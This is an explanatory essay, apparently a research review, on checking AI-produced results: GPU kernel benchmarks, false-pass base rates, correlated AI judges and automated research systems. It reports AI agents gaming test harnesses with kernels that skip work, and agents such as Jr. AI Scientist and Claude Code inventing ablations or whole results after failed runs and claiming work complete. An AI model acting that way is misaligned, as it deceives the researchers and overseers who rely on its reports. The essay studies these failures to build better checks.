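The first runs of a program are often slower than later ones, and a GPU's clock speed changes as it works. Sakana discarded 25 warm-up runs and averaged the next 2,000. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia researchers locked the clock speed and counted only the time spent on the GPU, because launching a very small kernel can take longer than running it.

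Averaging reduces random noise but not a bias that affects every run. Li and colleagues look for bias by timing the reference program against a second copy of itself, which should give a speedup of 1x. After ten warm-up runs, they time each copy in three batches of 20 and vary which copy goes first. They report a kernel's speedup only if the timings vary by at most 5% and the 95% interval for the ratio includes 1 and is no wider than 0.1. Sakana's launch benchmark would probably have failed this test, because its two runs gave very different results.

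A timer can also stop before the GPU has finished, because the main program does not always wait for it. To catch this, Li and colleagues time each kernel with and without a forced wait for the GPU. If waiting makes the measured time at least three times as long, they can withhold approval.

### A physical lower bound

A GPU can't finish a task before its memory has delivered the data or its processors have done the arithmetic. Hari and colleagues calculate the minimum time for each and take the longer of the two:

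shortest time = max(arithmetic operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak memory bandwidth)

A kernel that reads a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 32-bit values, changes every value and writes the result has to move 134.2 MB, because the matrix occupies 67.1 MB and is both read and written. The SXM version of the H100 has a peak memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so the kernel needs at least about 40 microseconds. On the newer H200, which reaches 4.8 TB/s, the minimum is about 28 microseconds, so the tester has to know the exact card.

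This calculation is enough to reject the 374x ReLU kernel without reading its code. The input holds 1.61 billion values, and reading and writing them moves 12.9 GB. That takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 that Zhang and colleagues used. For a kernel that did all this work to be 374x faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take at least a second on an operation that should take a few milliseconds.

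The memory limit holds only if the kernel reads its data from the GPU's main memory. GPUs keep recently used data in a smaller, faster cache, and a test that repeats the same kernel may leave its inputs there. In Gallego's earlier paper, *Metal-Sci* (2026), two kernels for a fluid simulation reached 1.22 and 1.03 times the supposed hardware ceiling because their data fitted in the cache. The 67.1 MB matrix is only somewhat larger than the H100's 50 MB cache, so a legitimate kernel might finish in slightly under 40 microseconds. Clearing the cache between runs, or using much larger inputs, makes the limit more reliable.

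Hari and colleagues mark a kernel as suspicious if it runs more than 10% faster than the bound. They calculate the bound for 16-bit arithmetic, because a kernel may legitimately use lower precision than the task's 32-bit inputs suggest. The bound also depends on which work the tester thinks is necessary. A bound that counts the full convolution would flag Sakana's 124x kernel, although that kernel breaks no physical law. Testers therefore need to read a flagged kernel's code to judge whether its shortcut is legitimate.

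Passing the check is weak evidence that a kernel's speedup is real. The detector rarely flagged kernels in the Nvidia experiments, because most that skipped work still took longer than the minimum time. If a good kernel would take three times the minimum, one that skips half the work can still pass.

### Language models as reviewers

Sakana added three language-model verifiers to its newer system to predict from a kernel's code whether it would compile, use memory correctly and give the right numbers. Their accuracies were 0.82, 0.80 and 0.73. Sakana tuned each verifier on 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so guessing would score 0.5. With so few examples, the 0.73 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Sakana reports that the verifiers did about as well on some 20 new kernels, also a small sample.

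Verifiers with this accuracy can save time. Sakana's system wrote eight kernels per round, and only the four with the most votes went on to the GPU. The share of valid kernels in forward-pass tasks rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. But the verifiers can't replace running the kernels, especially for numerical correctness, where they were wrong about a quarter of the time. They also didn't check whether the baseline was slow or the task trivial.

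Language models are more useful when they review kernels that have already passed the tests. Zhang and colleagues had two models read 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests. Both models objected to the same six, and a manual check found that four exploited the test and two were legitimate. Hari and colleagues gave their reviewer the reference program and the lower-bound calculation as well as the kernel. In one configuration, their filters lowered the average speedup from 5.34x to 2.85x.

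Instructions like those in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* were a poor substitute for this review. When Hari and colleagues added rules against cheating to GPT-5-mini's prompt, the number of attempts flagged for cheating fell in two of four configurations and rose in the other two, once from 50 to 95.

The same group used its reviewer to re-examine the kernels in Sakana's archive for 59 KernelBench tasks that matter to current language models. For each task, the reviewer read the fastest kernel labelled correct. If it found that the kernel cheated or only called existing PyTorch functions, it rejected the kernel and moved on to the next fastest. Two tasks had no correct kernel. Of the other 57, the reviewer accepted a kernel for 52 and rejected every candidate for five. It read 450 kernels, which implies 398 rejections.

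This doesn't mean that 88% of the archive is bad. The reviewer started with the fastest kernels, where false results are most likely, and stopped at the first acceptable one. The archive has roughly 70 kernels labelled correct per task, so the five tasks without an acceptable kernel could account for most of the rejections. Some of the rejected kernels gave correct answers and were rejected only because they contained no new GPU code.

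The accepted kernels averaged a 1.13x speedup over PyTorch by Sakana's own timings. Hari and colleagues did not repeat those timings, so any errors in them remain in the average. They were also comparing the archive with their own system. Still, the average is far below the 10 to 100x in the launch post.

### The cost of a strict test

A tester can also test the harness itself. *KernelAudit* compared six existing validators, the programs that accept or reject kernels, with its own stricter audit of 716 kernels. Of the kernels that each validator accepted and the audit could decide, between 52% and 67% failed the audit. The researchers had built some of the kernels to test the audit, so these are not the error rates to expect in ordinary use. The validators also rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that the audit passed. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) uses a more controlled method, planting known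 faults in working kernels to see whether a benchmark's checker detects them.

A stricter test leaves more cases undecided. Li and colleagues compared the existing validators with their audit on 232 tasks. For each task, every method had to pick a kernel or decline. The existing validators picked one for 40% to 90% of the tasks, and 15% to 41% of their picks were unsafe. The audit picked one for only 62 tasks. Of these picks, 60 were clean, one was unsafe and one had no independent review.

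## How likely a result that passed its check is to be real

Even a strict check accepts some wrong results. If nearly all the candidates it tests are wrong, these false passes can outnumber the real results. The chance that a result is real, given that it passed, is

P(real | passed) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of candidates that are real advances, s is the chance that a real advance passes the check, and f, the false-pass rate, is the share of wrong candidates that pass.

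Suppose that 0.1% of candidates are real (p = 0.001), and that the check passes 95% of real candidates (s = 0.95) and 1% of wrong ones (f = 0.01). These numbers are illustrative. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are real, and 95 of those pass. Of the 99,900 wrong candidates, 999 also pass. Only 95 of the 1,094 candidates that pass are real, or about 9%, even though the check classifies about 99% of all candidates correctly.

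Even if the check accepted every real result (s = 1), the share of passed results that are real would still be only about 9%. Cutting f to 0.001 instead raises it to 49%. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, for a system that draws many candidates and picks one that passes. False passes limit the system's accuracy however many candidates it draws, while wrongly rejecting real results only makes it slower to find one.

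Google DeepMind has published a rare measurement of how often results that passed a check are real. In December 2025, its mathematics agent, Aletheia, tried 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and the agent's own verifier passed 212 answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these. Of those 200, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, and only 13 (6.5%) also addressed the problem Erdős had meant. The verifier had therefore passed at least 137 wrong answers out of at most 637, a false-pass rate of at least 21%.

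### When the highest score wins

A search needs only one false pass to produce a false headline. If N wrong candidates each have a chance f of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With f = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance of at least one false pass is 63%. With N = 10,000, it is over 99.99%, with ten false passes on average. In an archive as large as Sakana's, which holds 30,615 kernels, a flaw too rare to turn up in a hundred test cases could appear many times. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) points out that AI makes each attempt cheaper, so researchers can make more attempts and report only the best.

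The formula assumes that candidates pass or fail independently. Programs descended from one another often share a flaw, so false passes tend to cluster. A search is therefore less likely to contain any false passes than the formula implies, but more likely to contain many if it contains one.

The 9% in the example applies to a result picked at random from those that passed. Developers usually announce the result with the best score, which can be less likely to be real, because a kernel that skips its work can run faster than every kernel that does it.

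In drug research, false results can take up most of the top of a ranking. Researchers use docking programs to estimate how well each molecule in a huge library would fit a protein, then make and test a few of the top-scoring ones. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) examined a search of 1.3 billion molecules. Over 98% of the top 100 scored well only because the program had modelled them in the wrong chemical form. Such errors were almost absent below the top 100,000.

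In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one molecule in 100,000 gets a falsely high score. A library of a million then contains ten such molecules, which fill at most a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill the whole list. Small trial searches rarely reveal the problem because they contain so few of these molecules. One remedy is to choose molecules from several ranges of the ranking. In simulations of the larger libraries, this cut the share of false hits among the chosen molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

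Real results can have higher scores on average and still lose. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) work out when this happens in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Suppose that both groups' scores follow normal distributions, with a higher average μ for real results but a larger standard deviation σ for wrong ones. The best wrong score catches up with the best real score after roughly

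n* = exp((μ_real − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_real)²))

candidates. If real results average three points more, and the standard deviations are 1 for real results and 2 for wrong ones, n* is about 90. Picking the best of ten would then favour real results much more than picking the best of 10,000. The estimate is rough and leaves out p. If real results are rare, the wrong ones catch up sooner.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

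A winning score is likely to be too high even if the check has no flaw. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 1,000 options, the highest averages about 3.2.

The exaggeration shrinks if the options differ in true value, because the one that looks best is then more likely to be the best. But it shrinks slowly, and is still 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart. The original paper put it at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) traced that figure to an error in their simulation that a reader outside the project had pointed out.

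Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the estimate with what was known beforehand. If earlier gains in a field averaged m and a new measurement is x, a better estimate under normal distributions is

m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true gains and σ is that of the measurement error. If the two are equal, the formula halves the distance between the new result and the earlier average. Researchers often skip such corrections. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, sampled 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two used an evaluation method that lets this effect inflate the reported benefit.

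Measuring the winner again on fresh data also removes this bias, because the lucky error is unlikely to recur. The bias should be small for a kernel timed thousands of times and larger for a machine-learning experiment run with only a few random seeds. But repeating the measurement does not fix a flaw in the check, such as the one that let Sakana's triangular kernel pass.

Goodhart's law covers both problems. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. The optimizer's curse is an example of the "regressional" mechanism, where the score is an imperfect guide to the goal. In the "extremal" mechanism, the search reaches unusual candidates for which the score no longer tracks the goal. The "causal" mechanism comes from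 improving something that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it, such as the length of an answer. In the "adversarial" mechanism, the system manipulates the measure. A kernel that returns leftover memory could be extremal or adversarial, depending on whether the model produced it in order to exploit the test.

How much harm this does depends on how extreme the scoring errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect if the errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scores indicates a worse result. In simulations with such errors in *Whether or Where?* (2026), picking the highest-scoring result from more candidates eventually gave worse results. In another set of simulations, it became worse than picking at random.

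In kernel benchmarks, most measured speedups may well be roughly right while a few are wrong by a factor of 100 or more. If so, a reader could learn little about a benchmark's record result from the average error across the whole benchmark.

### Adding a second check

Suppose the 1,094 results that passed in the example go through a second check with the same rates as the first. The outcome depends on how many of the first check's false passes the second check also accepts.

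| Second check | Real results left | False passes left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Independent errors: accepts 1% of the false passes | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Accepts 60% of the false passes | 90 | 599 | 13% |
| Accepts 90% of the false passes | 90 | 899 | 9% |

The second check accepts 1% of all wrong candidates in each of these cases, so it looks equally good in all of them when tested alone. The difference appears only when a tester runs it on wrong results that the first check accepted. The second check has to reject about 91% of those for a result that passes both checks to have an even chance of being real.

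Checks that share code, data or assumptions tend to accept the same wrong results. Kimi K3's tests used the same wrong interpretation of a material parameter as its solver, so passing them added almost no evidence that the result was real. A completeness checker built from the list of scheduled runs has the same weakness, and running KernelBench's original harness twice would repeat its flaw. Comparing a kernel's time with the hardware limit uses different information, so it is more likely to catch errors the harness missed.

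Errors can be correlated even when the authors work separately. Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority answer. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) studied 27 versions written independently at two universities from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same inputs much more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that small differences in how the teams worked would probably do little to prevent this.

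Panels of AI reviewers have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time; nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

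effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For k = 9 judges and r = 0.391, this gives 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6.

More accurate models can make more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. These figures imply that when one model was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60% of the time. If that rate carried over to checking research, passing a second model's check would raise the 9% in the example only to 13%. Judging short responses is a different task, so the rate for research could be higher or lower.

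Using a model from another company doesn't reliably solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer had more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Smaller open-weight models made different mistakes from the frontier models. Adding five of them to a panel of six frontier models roughly doubled the effective number of independent votes and raised the accuracy of the majority verdict from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, so a checker has to be accurate as well as different.

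### Why p and f are rarely known

The share of a system's candidates that are real, p, is usually a guess, because measuring it would mean checking them all. An average from easier work is a poor substitute. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a small model that solved 20.9% of school mathematics problems on a single attempt. With 32 attempts and a checker that gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the chosen answer was right 53.1% of the time. The formula predicts about 70% if p is set to 20.9%. The prediction is probably too high because problems differ in difficulty, and on the hardest ones most of the answers that pass are false. Breakthroughs concern hard problems, so using a system's average success rate as p makes claimed breakthroughs look too credible.

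The false-pass rate also depends on what is being checked. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran them through a much larger set of tests. Programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often, even though every model had faced the same ordinary tests.

It takes a lot of evidence to show that f is very low. If a check rejects n wrong candidates in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that f is below about 3/n. In the example, a result that passed a single check would be 90% likely to be real only if f were about 1 in 9,500, and to show that, the check would have to reject about 28,000 wrong candidates without one false pass. Butler and Finelli describe the same difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software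 Reliability*. They also argue that experiments can't show that separately written programs fail independently when failure rates are very low.

Even a good estimate can become outdated during a search, because false passes spread when a system builds on its highest-scoring programs, as Sakana's did. If f rose from 1% to 10% in the example, the share of real results would fall from 9% to about 1%. To prevent false passes from spreading, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate agent inspect each program before later ones can copy it.

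Training can have the same effect. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the language model judge to accept wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a check on style. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found little sign of newly learned exploits when it trained models on faulty programming tests. Of 11 error patterns, 9 were at least as common among the false passes before training as after, so the faulty tests had mostly rewarded mistakes the models already made.

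A developer can estimate P(real | passed) without knowing p or f by having outsiders grade a random sample of the results that passed. Feng and colleagues did much the same with nearly all of theirs. If the search learns from its scores, the sample should come from its final rounds. The highest-scoring results should be graded separately, since a random sample may miss the rare false passes among them.

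## Checking that the experiments were run and support the paper

An outsider can grade a kernel by running it again. Grading a research paper takes longer because the paper describes many experiments and states its conclusions in words. The grader has to check that each experiment was run as described and that its result supports the conclusion. The first systems that wrote whole papers had built-in checks, but none of them did this.

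### The first AI Scientist

Sakana AI and its academic partners released the AI Scientist in August 2024. It ran on models now long out of date, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but later systems inherited much of its design. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe how a person first supplied a template, a small working experiment such as training a tiny language model on Shakespeare. The system then proposed changes to the template, tested them and wrote a paper about each one, for about $10 to $15 per paper.

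The novelty check searched Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and each model judged whether its own ideas were new. Across the four models in the 2024 paper, 515 of 616 ideas (84%) passed.

If the code crashed or ran too long, the system sent the error message to its coding assistant, which could try again up to four times. This check only tests whether the program finishes, so it can miss a program that measures the wrong thing.

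The last check was an automated reviewer based on GPT-4o. Its average accuracy on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 was 65%, nearly the same as the later version's. It also leaned towards acceptance, accepting 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, nearly twice the rate for human reviewers. It read only the paper's text and could not see the figures.

No check compared the finished paper with the experiments. The developers relied instead on an instruction to include only results the system had directly observed. They added it because an early prompt had told the system always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies, and the system sometimes invented a whole table of ablations when it had run none.

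Lu and colleagues also inspected some papers themselves. In one, the numbers in the main table exactly matched the experiment logs, but the text described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower was better on that measure. The paper also named the wrong model of GPU, because the system had no access to that information. They advised readers of the 2024 papers not to take the scientific content at face value and to check the code by hand before trusting a result.

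### An outside evaluation

In February 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, which they believed was the first thorough independent test of the system. They asked it to make recommender systems, which predict what a user will like, more energy-efficient. Their template trained a simple model on 100,000 film ratings. They supplied two ideas, and the system, running on GPT-4o, added ten.

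Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. The developers reported a similar failure rate, about half, in the 2024 paper, where GPT-4o completed experiments for 69 of the 136 ideas that had passed its novelty check.

The other seven experiments each produced a manuscript, and four of these manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. The errors were in both the experimental settings and the results. Beel and colleagues do not distinguish numbers the system invented from real ones it copied wrongly.

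The novelty check passed all 12 ideas. One was micro-batching, a standard machine learning technique in which a model learns from small groups of examples at a time. That experiment crashed, so the false "novel" label never reached a manuscript. Another idea, e-fold cross-validation, is stronger evidence against the check. Beel and Baumgart had published it in 2024 and gave it to the system under its published name. The system labeled it novel, and its manuscript cited none of the existing papers, although they use the same name and are in Semantic Scholar.

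That experiment also shows that a run can finish without carrying out the planned experiment. Cross-validation estimates a model's accuracy by training it several times and testing it each time on a different part of the data. The usual version fixes the number of parts in advance, while the e-fold version tries to save energy by using fewer. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five parts, but its code used two every time. The system also failed to rerun the usual version as a baseline, yet presented the e-fold version as superior. According to Beel and colleagues, the e-fold version can save energy but cannot perform better.

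The automated reviewer rejected all seven manuscripts, but it missed the most serious faults. It often objected that the research used a single small dataset, which was the researchers' choice and not the system's. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that conferences had accepted, so its rejection is weak evidence about the quality of any particular paper.

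The evaluation covers only one topic, one dataset and one template. It also used GPT-4o, although the developers had reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better papers. The counts are too small to give precise rates, even for the 2024 system. But one documented case is enough to show that a kind of error can get past the checks.

### An energy saving that the run did not show

In another of the seven manuscripts, the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient learning algorithm. The experiment had finished and produced three relevant results:

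| Measurement | Result | Does it support an energy saving? |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Fell from 116 to 115 seconds | Weakly, if the difference is real and power use did not rise |
| Memory use | Increased | No |
| Prediction error | Fell | No, this measures accuracy |

Energy is average power multiplied by time, so if the computer drew the same power in both runs, finishing one second sooner would save about 0.9% of the energy. A 0.9% rise in average power would cancel that saving, and Beel and colleagues don't mention any power measurements among the manuscript's evidence.

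The one-second difference might also be timing noise, and none of the manuscripts gave confidence intervals. The manuscript that reported the difference did not discuss this possibility or explain why an algorithm that used more memory should count as more efficient.

Beel and colleagues also found it odd that an algorithm designed to save energy had become more accurate. I think this is their weakest objection. Stopping training early, for example, saves time and can make a model more accurate on new data, because the model has less chance to memorise its training data. But the improved accuracy doesn't show that the algorithm saved energy.

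None of the built-in checks covered this fault. The idea had passed the novelty search, the code had run to the end, and the automated reviewer had rejected the manuscript without flagging the problem. The claim was unsupported even if every number was accurate, so someone had to compare what the experiment measured with the paper's conclusion.

### The reproduction of July 2025

In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan repeated the evaluation in July 2025 with the same version of GPT-4o, the same film ratings and the same research goal. Three of eight experiments failed. Papoyan informally judged all five of the system's ideas to be already known, but the system labelled four of them novel. This time the novelty check's errors reached finished work, since one of the five completed manuscripts was about choosing a batch size, a textbook topic.

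The reproduction supports the earlier findings on crashes and novelty. It adds less evidence about invented numbers, because Papoyan compared the numbers in each abstract with the tables in the same paper, and that comparison can't expose a wrong number that appears in both places. Papoyan was also a student at the University of Siegen, where Beel and Baumgart worked, so this second run of nearly the same test wasn't fully independent.

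Sakana AI does not seem to have replied directly to either evaluation. Its best defence is that the 2024 paper had already disclosed many of these faults, including wrong implementations and invented results. But the paper's abstract said the system could produce papers that its own reviewer judged to be above the acceptance threshold of a top conference. Someone who read only the abstract would have had little reason to check the code.

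### A flawed paper that passed peer review

The second version, released in April 2025, no longer needed a template. It wrote its own starting code, tried many variants in parallel and repeated the best experiments with different random seeds. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) also describes a new check that uses a model that can read images to compare each figure with its caption and the text about it.

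This version wrote the paper that passed review at the ICLR workshop, with scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so its bar was much lower than the main conference's. The team also chose only three of about 40 ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that the organisers skipped their final review, at which they could in theory have rejected the paper, because they knew it would be withdrawn.

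The paper tested whether a penalty during training would help a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways, using arithmetic expressions as the test case. It reported that the penalty did not help. When the team examined the paper and its code, it found several faults:

- The training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. A network can answer a question it has already seen from memory, so the test was a poor measure of how well the network handled new expressions.
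- The text suggested that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, its running memory of what it has read. The code applied it to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network.
- One caption misinterpreted the results in its figure.
- Another figure showed one type of network clearly beating a second type, which contradicted the text.

The overlap weakens even a negative result, because memorised answers would have raised the scores both with and without the penalty and could have hidden a real difference.

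Two of the three workshop reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews, and neither review mentions any of these faults. One reviewer, who reported being confident in the assessment, described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, which is the misunderstanding the team had warned about. Nobody could have measured the overlap from the manuscript alone. But any careful reader could have noticed the contradiction between the figure and the text, which the system's own figure check had also missed.

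Yamada and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these faults, and they concluded that the paper was not good enough for the main conference. But they still called it "technically sound" and thought it deserved a place at the workshop. That verdict is generous, because so many of the expressions in the test were not new, as they were supposed to be.

The March 2026 journal version comes closest to replying to the system's critics. In it, Lu and colleagues write that the system's common failures include implementing the main idea incorrectly, making errors in the experiments and citing sources inaccurately. They also warn that AI systems may continue to be confidently wrong, which would prevent people from trusting their output.

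### Side experiments that nobody ran

Jr. AI Scientist, a system from the University of Tokyo, was built to produce better papers by starting from a published paper and its code. It used the coding agent Claude Code to improve the paper's method. The developers published a risk report in November 2025. In the three papers they checked, they found no citations of nonexistent papers and no methods that leaked test data.

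But at least two of the three papers described side experiments that the system had never run, even though its developers had told it not to do this. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* notes that the invented experiments tended to appear in the ablations and analysis rather than in the main results, where people would notice them more easily.

The system's design helps explain this. Its second stage ended only when a working program beat the original method, so a main result existed by the time the system wrote a paper. Ablations and further analysis had no comparable test. The writing agent could describe an extra experiment, and no later step checked that its files existed.

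After the system had stopped running experiments, it sent each draft to automated reviewers, which sometimes asked for more thorough ablation studies. A human researcher would go back and run these, but the writing agent often invented them, and the review score rose. The early AI Scientist likewise invented its table of ablations when its prompt required results that it had not collected.

An automated reviewer can make a paper less truthful while raising its score. The developers told the agent again, in stronger terms, not to invent data, but this was not enough. Giving the agent a clear, detailed summary of every experiment and its result helped more, probably because it then had real results to report. Even with both measures, the agent still invented some data.

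The developers also found a subtler mismatch in one paper, which described a processing step that the code included as an option but the experiments never used. A reviewer who searched the code for that step would have found it and might have concluded that the description was accurate. To discover the mismatch, the reviewer would have had to check the settings of the actual run.

### Invented results after a failed run

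The main results in the Jr. AI Scientist papers were real. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found a worse problem, in which the agent invented the data for the main experiment. The benchmark contains 201 research tasks drawn from machine-learning workshops and is the source of the widely quoted figure that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases.

The 80% refers to eight of ten tasks, all carried out by one agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark also tested six models on generating ideas and writing proposals, but those tests involved no experiments and are not included in the 80%. The researchers picked the ten tasks by hand, and even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the true rate.

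An automated judge made up of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified the eight cases. The two models scored each piece of work separately. Unlike the AI Scientist's reviewer, the judge could read the code and execution logs as well as the paper. It reported that the results in these cases came from synthetic or placeholder data, not from the experiment the agent was supposed to run.

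Human experts, who mostly relied on the papers, found some of the same problems by noticing implausible numbers. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5 on one measure, but the paper gave 0.65. The judge found more cases than the experts did.

In one case that Chen and colleagues trace in detail, a human reviewer thought the reported fit between predictions and data was unrealistically good, and the judge found the problem in the code. The team then read the execution log and saw that the agent had tried to run the experiment, failed, and generated simulated results instead. Because these three kinds of evidence agree, the finding is much more secure than one based on the judge's verdict alone.

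According to the team, the problem often began with a crash or missing software. The agent then invented results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions forbade fabrication. Checking only whether the code runs without errors would make this worse, because a script that generates random numbers is much easier to run than a real experiment. The first AI Scientist's retry loop would have accepted such a script.

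The judge's verdicts also need some caution. Synthetic data is legitimate if the paper discloses it and limits its claims accordingly, so a judge has to compare the code with the text, not just look for generated data. One of the two judging models was also the model inside the agent, and it gave the experiments noticeably higher scores than Gemini did. Any leniency would make the judge miss cases, so it does not explain the high count.

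When Chen and colleagues had MLR-Agent, their own simple system, write complete papers with three different models, the average scores were between 7.4 and 7.8 out of 10 for clarity, but between 3.3 and 4.1 for soundness. They also ran AI Scientist-v2 on the same ten tasks, and they describe fabricated results as a widespread problem in existing research agents, but the 80% figure does not include that system. That figure is for an agent from early 2025 and can't be applied to the agents of late 2026, which the next section covers.

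### Matching each experiment to code, a log and a claim

These cases suggest a procedure for anyone who has access to the system's files. First, list every experiment that the paper describes, including any that appear only in a passing sentence about an ablation or a figure. Then check each one in this order:

1. **Find the code.** Check that it does what the paper describes, on the data the paper names. For the workshop paper, this step exposes both the overlap between the training and test sets and the penalty on the wrong part of the network. It also exposes scripts that generate placeholder results. If there is no code for an experiment, treat the experiment as not run.
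2. **Find the log of the run.** Check that the program finished, that it used the settings in the paper, and that the baseline ran under the same conditions. This exposes the optional step that no experiment used, as well as the cross-validation test that never went beyond two parts. The log has to come from the computer that ran the program, because an agent that invents a result can also invent a summary of the run.
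3. **Compare the result with the claim.** Check that the experiment measured the quantity in the claim, that the change is in the right direction, and that it is larger than the normal variation between runs. The energy-efficiency manuscript fails here, and so does the "improvement" from 0.090 to 0.093.

A reader with little time can start with the ablations and anything the system added after a review, because most of the results that Jr. AI Scientist made up were there. Beel and colleagues recommend that developers release the prompts, the intermediate versions of the code and the abandoned runs with each paper. Without at least the code and the logs, an outsider can still spot an implausible number or a contradiction between a figure and the text, but cannot confirm that an ordinary-looking experiment took place.

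## Checking an agent's claim that the work is complete

To find experiments missing from a paper, a checker needs a list of the required work written before the agent started. Matching each reported experiment to its code and log won't reveal the missing ones. The benchmark *Into the Unknown*, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, provides such a list for 15 open research problems. It also lets each agent decide when it has finished, so it tests how far an agent's claim to be finished can be trusted.

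### How the benchmark works

Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers, choosing work that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. The subjects range from plasma physics to materials science, and all the experiments run on computers. In one problem, the agent has to find a version of a quantum algorithm that needs fewer computing resources. In another, it has to find how much hardware noise a method can tolerate before its answer is wrong. About half of the problems have no single score to improve, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

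Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a task specification. The specification listed the files to deliver, the settings to leave unchanged, the results that would count as success, and the rules of conduct, such as that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. Lee and colleagues turned these requirements into two rubrics, an integrity rubric for judging whether the submission is trustworthy and another for judging whether it is complete and meets the scientist's standard. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

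The agents had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, eight H200 GPUs. In early trials they often stopped before their submissions were finished, so the researchers restarted an agent whenever it ended its session, for up to five rounds, and had it assess the state of its own work. The restarts stopped once the agent judged its submission complete, and no built-in check followed that judgment.

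GPT-6 Astra then graded every submission four times. A condition counted as met only if the model judged it met in at least three of the four gradings, and a submission passed the integrity check only if it met every condition in the integrity rubric.

### What the nine agents submitted

None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The running times in this table come from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who re-analysed the benchmark's data.

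| Agent | Passed the integrity check (of 15) | Met at least 90% of integrity conditions (of 15) | Average share of integrity conditions met | Median hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% | 19.5 |
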